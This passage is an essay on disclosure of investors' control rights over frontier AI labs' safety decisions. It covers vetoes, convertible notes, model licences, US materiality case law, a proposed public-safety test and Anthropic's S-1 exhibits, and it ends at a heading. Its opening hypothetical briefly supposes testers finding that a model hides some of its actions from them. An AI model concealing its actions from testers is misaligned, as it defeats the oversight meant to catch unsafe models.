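# What Frontier AI Labs Should Disclose About Investors' Control over Safety Decisions

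## How investors come to have a say in AI safety decisions

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Building these models takes more money than a start-up can earn in its first years, so Anthropic and OpenAI have raised tens of billions of dollars at a time from outside investors. Several of those investors also rent the labs computers for training models, sell the labs' models to customers, or build rival models. The contracts for these arrangements can give an investor or partner some say over what a lab does with a model, including one the lab has safety doubts about.

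Suppose a lab finishes training a model, and its testers find that the model hides some of its actions from them. The chief executive wants to hold it back for six months. Several parties outside the lab could overrule the delay or make it expensive. Directors chosen by an investor could replace the chief executive. A lender whose approval the lab needs for new borrowing could refuse it just when the delay has cut the lab's income. A cloud company with its own licence to the model might release it anyway. Even if the owner of the data center does nothing, the lab must pay rent every month whether or not the model is on sale.

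A safety decision is any decision to train, release, restrict, delay or withdraw a model, or to change its safeguards, so the delay in this example is one. A control right is a legal power that lets an investor or partner decide, block, delay or put a price on a lab's decision. This is broader than what company lawyers usually mean by control, because it includes putting a price on a decision. A landlord with no vote or veto can still make a six-month safety delay cost billions of dollars, and the directors will know that cost when they decide whether to delay.

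### How a lab pays for its models

The simplest way for a company to raise money is to sell shares. A share is a fraction of the company's ownership, and it normally brings a claim on profits and a vote at shareholders' meetings, where the main business is electing the board of directors. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, while the executives run the company day to day. Some shares, however, carry no vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by the company's "strategic business partners".

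Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors who choose a costly delay can cite these duties if they are accused of neglecting profit, but the duties do not require them to delay. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance these interests.

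A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. Until it converts, the holder is a lender, who is repaid before shareholders and usually has no vote but can attach conditions to the loan. If a $1 billion note converts at a price that values the company at $100 billion, and the company is by then worth $300 billion, the lender receives shares worth roughly $3 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, reported that the roughly $8 billion Amazon had invested since 2023 was worth about $74 billion on paper, according to an April filing. Of that, $42.2 billion was in convertible notes and $32 billion in nonvoting preferred stock (shares that rank ahead of ordinary ones for payment). Gains for noteholders can appear as losses in the company's accounts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, traced a reported loss of about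 $80 billion to the rising value of the notes, which Anthropic had to revalue as its share price went up.

Investors can also provide computing capacity instead of cash. A cloud credit is prepaid computing time that the lab can use only on the investor's own servers. Under a chip lease, a lab rents processors for a period of years. A lease can also be combined with a loan. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that notes involving the chip designer Broadcom cover Anthropic's chip rent, and that the interest compounds instead of falling due in cash. At 9% a year, a debt of $10 billion grows to about $15.4 billion in five years. Deferring the interest leaves the lab with more cash now but makes a long period without new revenue more dangerous later.

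One company can thus deal with a lab in several capacities. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, a lender to it, and a reseller of its Claude models through a service called Bedrock. Anthropic is also due to pay Amazon more than $100 billion over a decade for chips and cloud services, as Nolan reported. Google holds a stake of roughly 14% in Anthropic and promised in April 2026 to invest up to $40 billion more, while its subsidiary Google DeepMind develops the competing Gemini models. Anthropic also rents processors from SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the competing lab xAI, according to an Anthropic funding announcement on the website of GIC, a Singaporean state fund that has invested in Anthropic.

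Both sides have good commercial reasons for these deals. Computing capacity is scarce, and a lab can secure some by taking a cloud company's investment. The cloud company gets part of its money back as rent for that capacity and keeps its stake in the lab. Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026. A delay to a Claude model would hurt Amazon's sales through Bedrock and probably the value of its stake, though the rent might keep coming in. But not every investor necessarily wants speed. Google's interest is less clear, because a delay to Claude leaves more room for Gemini.

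An investor's influence over a lab depends on how badly the lab needs the next payment. Mowshowitz estimates from the October filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so it could withstand a late release more easily than most young companies. But it had also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. The cash would cover about a sixth of that, and the rest has to come from future sales or future investors.

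### Four kinds of control right

Investors can hold four kinds of control rights over a lab: rights over the choice of directors, rights to consent or be consulted, rights over the use and release of models, and conditions attached to the compute and money they provide.

Shareholders do not normally vote on whether to release a model, but they may influence the decision indirectly by electing directors, who can dismiss an executive who decided to hold it back. A board seat also gives an investor access to information. So does the weaker role of board observer, which allows someone to attend meetings and see board papers but not to vote. Some labs have tried to keep the power to choose directors away from investors. At Anthropic, for example, a trust with no financial stake elects most of the directors.

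A consent right, or veto, is a contract or charter term that bars a company from taking certain actions without the holder's approval. These usually include actions such as issuing new shares, taking out large loans, merging and changing the charter. A consent right can affect decisions about a model even if it doesn't mention models. For example, if a lab can afford to delay a model by six months only by borrowing, a holder who can veto the loan can in effect veto the delay. A consultation right is weaker. The lab must inform or consult the holder before a decision, but the holder can't block it. This takes the lab some time and gives the holder early warning, which is more useful if the holder sells a rival model.

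When a partner has rights over the use and release of a lab's models, the lab's decisions about those models may not bind the partner. A partner may hold a licence to run a model, sell access to it or build products on it. If the partner has its own copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and the licence has no exception for safety, the model can stay on sale elsewhere after the lab withdraws it from its own service. Microsoft, under its successive agreements with OpenAI, is the best-known example of a partner with extensive rights of this sort.

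Conditions on compute and funding leave safety decisions with the lab but can make a pause more expensive. A lab that has made a compute commitment, a contractual promise to buy or pay for a set amount of computing capacity, must keep paying during a pause. Funding can also depend on results. Of the $40 billion that Google promised Anthropic, $30 billion was contingent on milestones, and Rijo found in the exhibits to the October filing that Google can tie that sum to revenue targets. An unreleased model earns nothing, so a long enough delay could make a lab miss such a target and hold up its next payment, even if no investor vetoed the release.

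An investor's voting rights are a poor guide to its influence. Amazon's preferred stock in Anthropic carried no votes, but the announcement on GIC's website names Amazon's cloud business as Anthropic's "primary cloud provider and training partner". The supply contract determines whether that position would matter in a dispute over a delayed model.

Investors with control rights may never use them, or may use them well. A cloud company that sells a dangerous model shares the lawsuits and the blame, and a cautious partner could veto a reckless release, which is a fair reason not to treat every control right as a hazard. But a right can affect decisions even if no one invokes it. A chief executive who knows that a late model will cost the lab its next $10 billion may never propose the delay. Outsiders would then find no vote, minutes or quarrel, only the contract term. Investors with no special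 rights can also have influence because they can decline to invest again, and no contract term records that influence.

### Private labs, listed labs and labs inside larger companies

How much outsiders can learn about these terms depends first on whether the lab is publicly traded. A private company sells shares to a limited group of investors, who bargain for the information they want, and it need not publish its accounts or contracts. While Anthropic was private, public information about its investors' stakes came largely from documents from other parties. Google's stake emerged from court documents, and the value of Amazon's came from Amazon's own filings. In June 2026 Nolan could only estimate Amazon's percentage, putting it in the mid-to-high teens. The exhibits that Anthropic filed in October contained a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, which suggests that the estimate was too high or measured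 something different.

A company going public must publish a registration statement before it first sells shares to the public, then annual and quarterly reports. It must also file its most important contracts, sometimes with passages blacked out. Early investors' vetoes commonly end when a company goes public, but supply contracts and model licences generally continue.

A confidential draft falls between the two positions. A company may send the SEC a draft registration statement for review without making it public. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, it must then publish the statement and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the round of meetings at which it pitches the shares to investors. A draft commits the company to very little. Anthropic (2026) announced its own on June 1 and said it gave the company "the option to go public". According to Euronews'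 *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), the public version followed on October 26, and trading on the Nasdaq exchange began on November 19, when the shares opened 34% above the offer price. Outsiders therefore had a little over three weeks to read the filing before trading began. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

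OpenAI is still private. On June 8, 2026, it announced that it had confidentially filed a draft for an IPO, but added that some of what it wanted to do was "likely easier as a private company" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Chief executive Sam Altman then ruled out 2026. In an interview, he called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given events in AI safety, and argued that OpenAI must be able to make decisions that do not obviously serve its shareholders (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

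That argument has some merit, since a company without a daily share price can disappoint investors more quietly. But staying private also keeps investors' contracts out of public view, and private investors often hold stronger rights than people who buy shares on an exchange. Outsiders have to take much of OpenAI's freedom to delay a model on trust.

The remaining large American developers are part of listed companies. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta does its AI work in-house. The parent company pays for the lab, mostly from its other businesses or its own fundraising, so no outside partner needs a stake in the lab. The parent's management can order a release. The parent's reports to shareholders cover the whole group, so an internal budget target or launch deadline that strongly affects a safety decision may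 be too minor, relative to the group's revenue, to appear in them.

### Who wants the terms published

Investors want to know what their shares are worth and what could go wrong. Anthropic's IPO filing has 93 pages of risk factors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors treat governance as another factor in the price. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, scored Anthropic's "governance optionality" at 8.0, with a range of 5.5 to 8.5 depending on what the filing revealed about founder control and the trust. Securities law serves investors, and its test for compulsory disclosure is whether a fact is material, meaning substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision.

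Regulators have different responsibilities. The SEC protects investors. A competition authority would look at a supplier that both owns part of a customer and competes with that customer. An agency that oversees AI safety needs to know whether a lab can carry out its published safety plan or whether a partner could prevent it from doing so.

Safety researchers read the same papers to learn who has the final say in a dispute. One of Mowshowitz's main findings in the October filing was that Anthropic's founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. That might reassure an investor who likes the founders, but a researcher who had counted on the trust to stop a dangerous release would see a gap in the safeguards.

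The public has the weakest position and arguably the largest stake. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders who dislike that risk can sell their shares, but people who own none still bear it. The public has little use for much of what investors want to know, such as the interest rate on a note, but would need to know whether a lender can demand repayment if a release is late.

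## When is a control right material?

The U.S. Supreme Court set the rules for which facts are material, and when a company may withhold them, in cases about mergers, a cold remedy and fuel oil. None involved AI, but the earliest concerned how much influence one investor had over a company.

### Influence short of control

In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries' voting shares from TSC's founder and his family. The founder left the board, five National nominees joined it, and National's president became its chairman. TSC's board then approved a sale of all TSC's assets to National in exchange for National securities. The two companies sent shareholders a joint proxy statement, the document that asks for their votes. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the statement omitted several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board and that both companies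 had told the SEC that National might be deemed TSC's parent.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) set the test that American courts still use. A missing fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would think it important when they vote. In other words, the fact must have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". Shareholders don't have to prove that they would have voted differently. The lower court had counted any fact a shareholder "might" consider important, but the justices thought this bar was too low because managers afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

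On the facts, the Supreme Court overturned a ruling in Northway's favor. The proxy statement had prominently shown National's 34% stake, its five nominees on a board of ten, and the jobs those nominees held at National. Anyone who read this already knew that National had influence, so the chairmanship was not so obviously important that a judge could call it material without a trial. But the Court added in a footnote that omitting the stake and the nominees would have been misleading as a matter of law, even if National had only some influence over TSC and did not control it.

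A lab would therefore be unwise to omit an investor's rights just because they fall short of control. But the "total mix" can also work in the lab's favor. Once readers know from a filing that a cloud company owns 14% of a lab and sells its models, the lab's lawyers can argue that the individual contract terms add little. Those terms may matter most for safety, because readers can't learn from an ownership percentage whether the cloud company could keep selling a model that the lab has withdrawn.

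### Events that may never happen

A veto over a loan matters only if the lab later needs the loan and the veto holder refuses it. *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) also concerned an event that might never have happened, a merger between Basic and Combustion Engineering. The companies began talks in 1976, and Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978 Basic's board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share, and people who had sold their Basic shares after the first denial sued.

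Basic wanted a clear rule under which merger talks would become material only once the two sides had agreed on price and structure. The justices refused, because investors can understand that a deal may collapse, and a rule that is easy for managers to follow may still exclude information that investors care about. The Court instead adopted a balancing test from a 1968 appeals court decision, which weighs the probability of an event against its expected magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity". For a merger, evidence of probability includes board resolutions and instructions to bankers. Evidence of magnitude includes the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price.

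Supporters of the clear rule had also argued that early talks need secrecy. The justices held that secrecy does not affect whether a fact is material, though it may affect whether a company has a duty to disclose it. By the same reasoning, a clause in a lab's contract can be material even if a cloud partner insists on keeping it confidential.

Applying *Basic* to investors' vetoes takes some care. The justices said they were not addressing other kinds of uncertain information, such as earnings forecasts. They also quoted an advisory committee's view that nobody can translate materiality "into a numerical formula". Judges weigh probability and magnitude together but don't normally multiply one by the other.

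Companies have also tried to use statistical significance as a cut-off for materiality. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011) concerned Zicam, a cold remedy that allegedly brought in about 70% of Matrixx's sales. According to the complaint, doctors had told the company of patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, and one researcher had seen ten such cases by September 2003. Matrixx kept predicting strong growth. In November 2003 it warned investors that product liability claims could hurt the business, without mentioning that two customers had already sued. In court it argued that so few reports could not be material because they did not show a statistically significant link between Zicam and loss of smell.

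The justices unanimously rejected that cut-off. But they did not make every report material, as WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases*, a law firm's note to clients, explains. "Something more" than the mere existence of reports is necessary, and it can come from the reports' "source, content, and context".

The AI industry is too young for anyone to know reliably how often investors overrule safety decisions, but after *Matrixx*, a lab can't treat that lack of data as proof that a control right is immaterial. One email in which a lender threatens to refuse a loan over a late model could be enough to show that the right is material, depending on who wrote it and how badly the lab needs the money. As with the Zicam warning, a lab might tell investors that its partners' interests "may differ" from its own when a partner has already objected to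 a delay.

Accountants have their own shortcut, which treats an error of less than 5% as probably immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts 5% as a first step but says that relying on it alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". A small error may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations, or affects the company's compliance with regulations, loan agreements or other contracts. Compliance is the most relevant of these to labs. If a lab must meet a revenue target to receive its next $10 billion of funding, for example, missing the target by 1% could cost it that funding.

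The bulletin gives the views of SEC staff and is not a binding rule. It covers errors in financial statements, and a footnote leaves open whether events can be material to investors for non-financial reasons. In practice, small percentages still help defendants. WilmerHale lists decisions in which judges treated errors of 1% to 3% as immaterial, although an appeals court in 2011 called 5% only a "good starting place".

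### When a company may stay silent

A material fact can stay secret, because investors who sue under the main antifraud rule must show more than an important omission. Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits false statements and half-truths, which mislead because of what they leave out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that it does not cover pure omissions, where the company says nothing on the subject.

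Even when an SEC rule requires a disclosure, investors can sue under Rule 10b-5(b) only if the omission made something the company did say misleading. The Supreme Court unanimously held this in a case against Macquarie, which owned terminals that stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulfur content of about 3%. In 2016 an international body adopted a 0.5% sulfur limit for shipping fuel, to apply by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. Its shares fell about 41% in 2018 after it announced that storage contracts had dropped, partly because of the declining market for that oil. An investor argued that SEC rules required Macquarie to disclose the threat and that its silence was therefore fraud. In rejecting that argument, the Court compared silence to a child not mentioning that he ate a whole cake, and a misleading omission to the child saying only that he had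 "dessert".

Suppose a lab writes in its annual report that its board alone decides when to withdraw a model, but a cloud partner holds a licence that lets it keep selling the model. That statement is probably a half-truth. If the lab writes nothing about withdrawals, investors have no claim under Rule 10b-5(b), however important the licence is. According to *Matrixx*, as quoted in the National Law Review, companies can limit what they must disclose under this rule "by controlling what they say to the market". Unfortunately, this means a lab that describes its safety process in detail takes on more legal risk than one that describes nothing.

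The law is stricter when a company sells shares through a registration statement. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if that document contains a false statement or half-truth, or omits a material fact "required to be stated therein". They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't. Section 11 covers Anthropic's registration statement of October 2026 but generally won't cover its later annual and quarterly reports.

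The table assumes that the fact in question is material.

| What the lab did | Investors' suit under Rule 10b-5(b) | Investors' suit under Section 11 (registration statement) | Action by the SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a false statement | Yes, if it acted knowingly or recklessly | Yes | Yes |
| Told a half-truth | Yes, if it acted knowingly or recklessly | Yes | Yes |
| Omitted a term that SEC rules require, without misleading anyone | No | Yes | Yes |
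| Omitted a term that no rule requires, without misleading anyone | No | No | No |

The last row leaves a gap for control rights. Whether a particular veto or licence falls into that gap depends on the SEC's list of required disclosures in Regulation S-K. Private labs have even more room to keep control rights from the public. Rule 10b-5 also applies to private share sales, but they can comply by telling the buyers in confidence.

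### An example with invented numbers

Take an imaginary lab worth $1 trillion. An investor can veto any large loan, and the lab would need one to get through a long delay. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the lab decides to hold back a model for safety reasons and the investor blocks the decision by vetoing the loan. If that happens, the lab's value falls by 5% on average. These numbers are invented.

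The expected loss in one year is 2% of 5%, or 0.1% of the lab's value:

0.02 × 0.05 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

At 0.1%, the billion dollars is far below the 5% rule of thumb and below the errors of 1% to 3% that judges have excused. A large technology company's share price can move that much in an hour for no clear reason. A lawyer could reasonably argue for leaving the veto out.

There is also a reasonable case for including the veto. It lasts for years, and the chance that the investor uses it at least once in ten years is about 18%. Expected losses over those ten years add up to roughly $10 billion, or 1% of the lab's value. If the investor also sells a competing model, that changes the veto's significance, much as National's presence on both sides of the deal mattered in *TSC*. The 2% yearly estimate is also uncertain. At 10% the expected yearly loss would be $5 billion, and at 0.2%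 it would be $100 million. The lab's managers make the first estimate, and they may prefer a low one.

So far the sum includes only losses to shareholders. To add everyone else, suppose that the 5% fall reflects a one-in-twenty chance of ruin: one forced release in twenty leads to an accident that bankrupts the lab and does $4 trillion of damage to people outside it. The expected damage is:

0.02 × 0.05 × $4 trillion = $4 billion a year

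Shareholders can lose no more than the $1 trillion their shares are worth, so their expected loss is still $1 billion a year. Even if the victims received the lab's whole value in compensation, they would bear the other $3 trillion themselves, an expected loss of $3 billion a year. If the damage were $40 trillion, the shareholders' expected loss would still be $1 billion. An investor who considers only the value of the shares therefore has no reason to count damage beyond that value.

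### A public-safety test

A separate public-safety test could cover what the investor's calculation leaves out. It would require a lab to publish a control right if there is a substantial likelihood that knowing about it would substantially change an informed outsider's view of whether the lab can delay, restrict or withdraw a model. No American court or agency applies this proposed test. The informed outsider is an imagined person, like the reasonable investor. This person understands how labs test and release models, has read the lab's safety policy and public filings, and owns none of its shares.

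The proposal's structure comes from *TSC*. A control right would be material only if disclosing it would change the outsider's view; it is not enough that it might. The disclosure would be compared with everything already public, so a lab would not have to publish a term that repeats what readers know. No one would have to prove that publication would prevent an accident.

In the invented example, the figure that matters most to the outsider is the share of safety decisions the investor blocks, not the yearly 2%. Suppose the lab tries to hold back a model for safety reasons once every five years on average, which is a 20% chance each year. If the investor blocks such a decision in 2% of years, it blocks one attempt in ten. The outsider had read a policy in which the lab promised to hold back any model that failed its tests. On learning of the veto, the outsider knows that this promise fails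 a tenth of the time for a reason the policy does not mention. That substantially changes what the outsider can expect from the lab, so the lab would have to publish the veto, even though it costs shareholders only 0.1% a year.

The same clause could fall outside the test at another lab. If that lab had enough cash to pay its bills for three years without new revenue, a refused loan would not stop a six-month delay. The lab would have to reapply the test whenever its cash fell or it made another large compute commitment.

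The evidence needed to show that a control right is material should depend on how directly the right affects the model. If a partner holds a copy of the model's weights and a licence with no exception for safety, the text of the contract is enough. A loan veto or a rental commitment also needs financial evidence of how many months the lab could last without income from the new model and whether anyone else would lend. Board minutes or messages showing that executives shortened a delay because of a partner would be stronger evidence than the contract or the lab's finances, but the test can't require them because a right may influence executives without any written record. Neither the size of an investor's stake nor the investor's known enthusiasm for fast releases would be enough on its own.

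A lab could rebut the evidence by producing a signed term that suspends the right during a safety delay. It would then have a good reason to publish that term as well.

### Double materiality in the EU

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive already requires some companies to report a sustainability matter if it has material effects on the company's finances or if the company has material effects on people and the environment in that area. Lawyers call this double materiality.

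The accompanying standards require companies to judge harm to people by how grave, how widespread and how hard to reverse it is. If the harm has not happened yet, companies must also consider how likely it is. This resembles the balance in *Basic*, except that magnitude here means the severity of the harm to the people affected. For possible human rights harms, severity takes priority over likelihood, so a company can't dismiss a very grave harm merely because it is unlikely.

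The EU narrowed the directive in February 2026 but kept double materiality. The directive now covers companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover. Groups based outside the EU are covered if they have more than €450 million in EU turnover and a large enough subsidiary or branch there, so large American labs could well qualify. These groups' first reports will cover the 2028 financial year.

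In the invented example, double materiality would correct the main fault in the investor's calculation, because the $4 trillion accident would count as an effect on people. But it might not lead the lab to disclose the veto. A lab could report at length on the harm its models might do and on its safety policies without mentioning that a lender can prevent it from following them. The directive starts from harm and is much broader than the public-safety test, which starts from the lab's power to hold back a model and covers who else can interfere with it. The narrower test suits contract terms better, but it is useless for many things the directive covers, such as a data center's water use.

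### Is the share price enough?

Many securities lawyers would say that a second test is unnecessary because harm to the public ends up harming shareholders. A dangerous release brings lawsuits, fines, new regulation and lost customers, and staff may leave, so people buying shares should want to know about anything that makes one more likely. Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose existential risks. If reasonable investors already care about safety, courts can use a test with fifty years of decisions behind it, and labs don't need separate lawyers for a second one.

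The argument is stronger for a public benefit corporation. The test in *TSC* concerns what matters to shareholders when they vote and does not mention price. Anthropic's shareholders own stock in a company with a stated public purpose, and only they can sue over how its directors balance that purpose against profit. A veto that keeps the directors from choosing caution could matter to those rights even if it had no effect on the share price. Courts have not settled how far that reasoning goes.

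Investor materiality probably covers the strongest rights. If a cloud company could veto any decision to withdraw a lab's main model, a reasonable investor would almost certainly want to know. Rights further from the model affect the lab's share price less, and damage beyond what the lab could pay doesn't affect it further. Some harms never cost the lab anything, because the victims can't prove which model hurt them or have no legal claim.

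A control right may also benefit shareholders. Suppose the veto forces the lab to release a model six months early, nothing goes wrong, and the lab earns an extra $20 billion. A gain can be material, just as a loss can, but shareholders who made money have no damages to claim. Private suits, which account for much of the enforcement of disclosure rules, would therefore be of little use against the kind of investor pressure that worries safety researchers most.

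The SEC could still require a disclosure for the public's benefit, even if shareholders would not sue over it. The Supreme Court noted in *TSC* that Congress gave the agency power to make proxy rules to promote "the public interest" as well as to protect investors. The SEC would have to explain, however, why a securities regulator should be the one to require the disclosure.

### Where the test would stop

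Critics of broader disclosure have a serious objection to any test that mentions the public, which is that the public has no single aim. Some people worry about extinction, and others about jobs, privacy or electricity bills. The reasonable investor is imaginary but is assumed to want a return, so judges can ask what affects it. If a lab had to disclose every fact that matters to "the public interest", it would have to disclose almost everything in its files, producing the avalanche of information that the justices feared in 1976.

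This is a good argument against a general public-interest standard. It has less force against the public-safety test, because the informed outsider has to judge only whether the lab can delay, restrict or withdraw a model. The chief executive's political donations and a data center's carbon footprint have no bearing on that. A penalty for canceling a data center lease might, if it is large enough to make a delay unaffordable. The reasonable-investor standard is also less precise than the objection implies. In *TSC*, the appeals court and the Supreme Court disagreed over whether the same omissions were plainly material.

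The word "substantially" is hard to apply because every bill a lab must pay makes a delay slightly harder. A regulator could use a numerical threshold as a first step, as the SEC staff does with the 5% rule. For instance, it might presume that a payment term meets the test if it would use up at least a quarter of the lab's cash during a six-month delay. For a lab with $40 billion in cash, a computing contract that costs $20 billion over those six months would easily qualify. A smaller contract could still qualify if missing a payment would let the supplier switch off the lab's computers.

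The lab's own lawyers would first decide whether a term is material, as they do now for disclosures to investors, and they would often have reasons to decide that it is not. A short list of terms that every lab must publish would give them less discretion, but it would miss any arrangement its drafters had not thought of.

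## What current securities rules reveal, tested on Anthropic's filing

American securities law already combines a general standard with a list. The SEC's Regulation S-K lists, in numbered items, what companies must disclose outside their financial statements. Several of these items, along with a few SEC forms, could make an investor's control rights public, though none was written with AI safety in mind.

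| Rule | When it applies | What readers learn | What can stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 601(b)(10), material contracts | A company has a material contract outside its ordinary business, or an ordinary one of a few listed types | The contract's text | Most ordinary supply and sales contracts |
| Item 601(b)(10)(iv), redaction | A company treats a contract term as confidential and judges it immaterial | That a term is missing | The term itself |
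| Item 403, large holders | An investor holds over 5% of a class of voting stock | The investor's name and stake | Holders of nonvoting stock |
| Item 404, related-party dealings | A director, an executive, a close relative of either, or an Item 403 holder has an interest in a deal above $120,000 | The parties, the amount and the interest | Deals with nonvoting investors, and loans from large holders |
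| Item 202, description of securities | A company registers shares | Votes, dividends, conversion rights and takeover defenses | Rights that one investor has by contract |
| Item 105, risk factors | Something makes the shares a risky investment | A warning in the company's own words | Exact terms |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.01 | A public company signs a material contract outside its ordinary business | The date, parties and main terms, within four business days | Contracts that become material later |
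| Schedule 13D, Item 6 | An investor passes 5% of a registered class of voting stock and may seek influence | The investor's agreements about the shares | Supply contracts and nonvoting stakes |
| Form D | A private company sells shares under a common exemption from registration | The amount raised and the number of investors | Investors' names and rights |

The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), a November proposal on executive pay, would also amend Items 403, 404 and 601. The existing rules stay in effect in the meantime (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms*, 2026).

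Anthropic amended its registration statement after October 26, so some of the October figures are out of date. The SEC declared the statement effective on November 18, the day Anthropic set the share price at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic (2026), the underwriters bought all the extra shares they had an option on, which brought the total sold to about $93.5 billion.

### The contracts a company must file

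Item 601(b)(10) is the rule most likely to expose a veto or a licence, because it requires the company to file the contract itself as an exhibit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 229.601* (2023) covers every material contract "not made in the ordinary course of business" that the company still has to carry out. A company filing its first registration statement must also include any such contract from the previous two years, even one that has ended.

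A company can keep ordinary business contracts private, however large, unless they belong to one of a few types. One is a contract on which the business is "substantially dependent", such as a contract to sell most of its products or buy most of its supplies. Another is a contract with a director or with "security holders named in the registration statement".

Anthropic filed 33 exhibits in October. Rijo's inventory lists, among others, an investors' rights agreement, five financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Broadcom and Google, a credit agreement, a chip lease and a stockholders' agreement. Two proxies let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote shares that belong to charities. Anyone can now search these documents for vetoes and conditions, which only the parties could do before.

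The inventory doesn't mention any contract for Anthropic to buy cloud capacity from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or for those companies to sell Claude. A reader would need the sales contracts to find out whether Amazon could keep selling a Claude model that Anthropic had withdrawn. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that sales through cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

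Anthropic can probably defend leaving the contracts out because it spreads its business among several partners. If those partners together account for 44% of its revenue, no single contract covers most of its sales. Its largest cloud commitment is to Google, for at least $121.3 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). That is only about 15% of the roughly $800 billion of computing it has promised to buy. A lab that relies heavily on four suppliers may therefore have to publish less than a lab that relies on one.

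The clause about security holders is harder to avoid. Read literally, it covers Amazon and Google, because the registration statement names both as investors. Anthropic would then have to file its contracts with them unless they were "immaterial in amount or significance", which is hard to argue for a $110 billion commitment to Amazon. On a narrower reading, the clause covers only the holders listed in the table of voting stock, and so does not cover Amazon or Google.

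Under a separate exemption, a company need not file the terms of long-term debt worth up to 10% of its total assets if it promises to give the SEC a copy on request. In an answer reproduced in PwC's *Section 246 Item 601*, SEC staff said that a company with notes worth 5% of its assets did not have to file the agreement under the material contracts rule either. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash before its offering and raised roughly $117 billion more in November, so the exemption probably covers loans of over $20 billion. The public might therefore never see a $15 billion loan agreement that gives the lender a veto over all further borrowing.

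The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, and the founders' company each have their own agreement. Anthropic filed these agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. Regulation S-K uses the number 99 for additional exhibits that a company wishes to file, so Anthropic may have published them by choice. The numbering doesn't prove this, but another lab with a similar trust might argue that it could keep the trust's terms private.

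### What Anthropic blacked out

Until 2019, a company that wanted to hide part of a filed contract had to ask the SEC for confidential treatment. Since April of that year, it can black out the passage first and explain itself only if the staff ask, according to Arnold & Porter (2019), a law firm. At first, the passage had to be both immaterial and likely to cause competitive harm if published. The SEC dropped the second condition in 2020, as Troutman's *SEC Eliminates "Competitive Harm" Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts* explains. Now the passage must only be immaterial and contain a type of information the company treats as private.

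SEC staff can demand an unredacted copy and the company's reasons for the redactions, and they can make the company restore what it removed. They later return or destroy these papers, so outsiders see the brackets marking each redaction but not the company's reasons for it.

Large parts of Anthropic's commercial agreements are blacked out. According to Rijo, the missing terms include chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the amounts of computing capacity tied to Amazon's, and several prices at which notes convert into shares.

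Chip prices are an ordinary trade secret, and outsiders have little need for them when judging whether Anthropic can delay a model. The revenue targets matter more because Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on them. As a made-up example, suppose a target is $100 billion a year. If Anthropic expects to earn $101 billion, delaying a major model by six months could cost it the funding, but if it expects $200 billion, the same delay might have no effect on the funding. Readers of the filing can learn that the condition exists, but not which of these situations Anthropic is in.

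Anthropic's lawyers could make the total-mix argument, since readers already know about the condition. That argument is weak for a number that determines whether Anthropic receives $30 billion, although it may be stronger if Google is unlikely to insist on the target. The SEC's decision to let the offering proceed doesn't settle the matter, because the agency has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", as stated on the cover page of Anthropic's statement.

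### Large investors without votes

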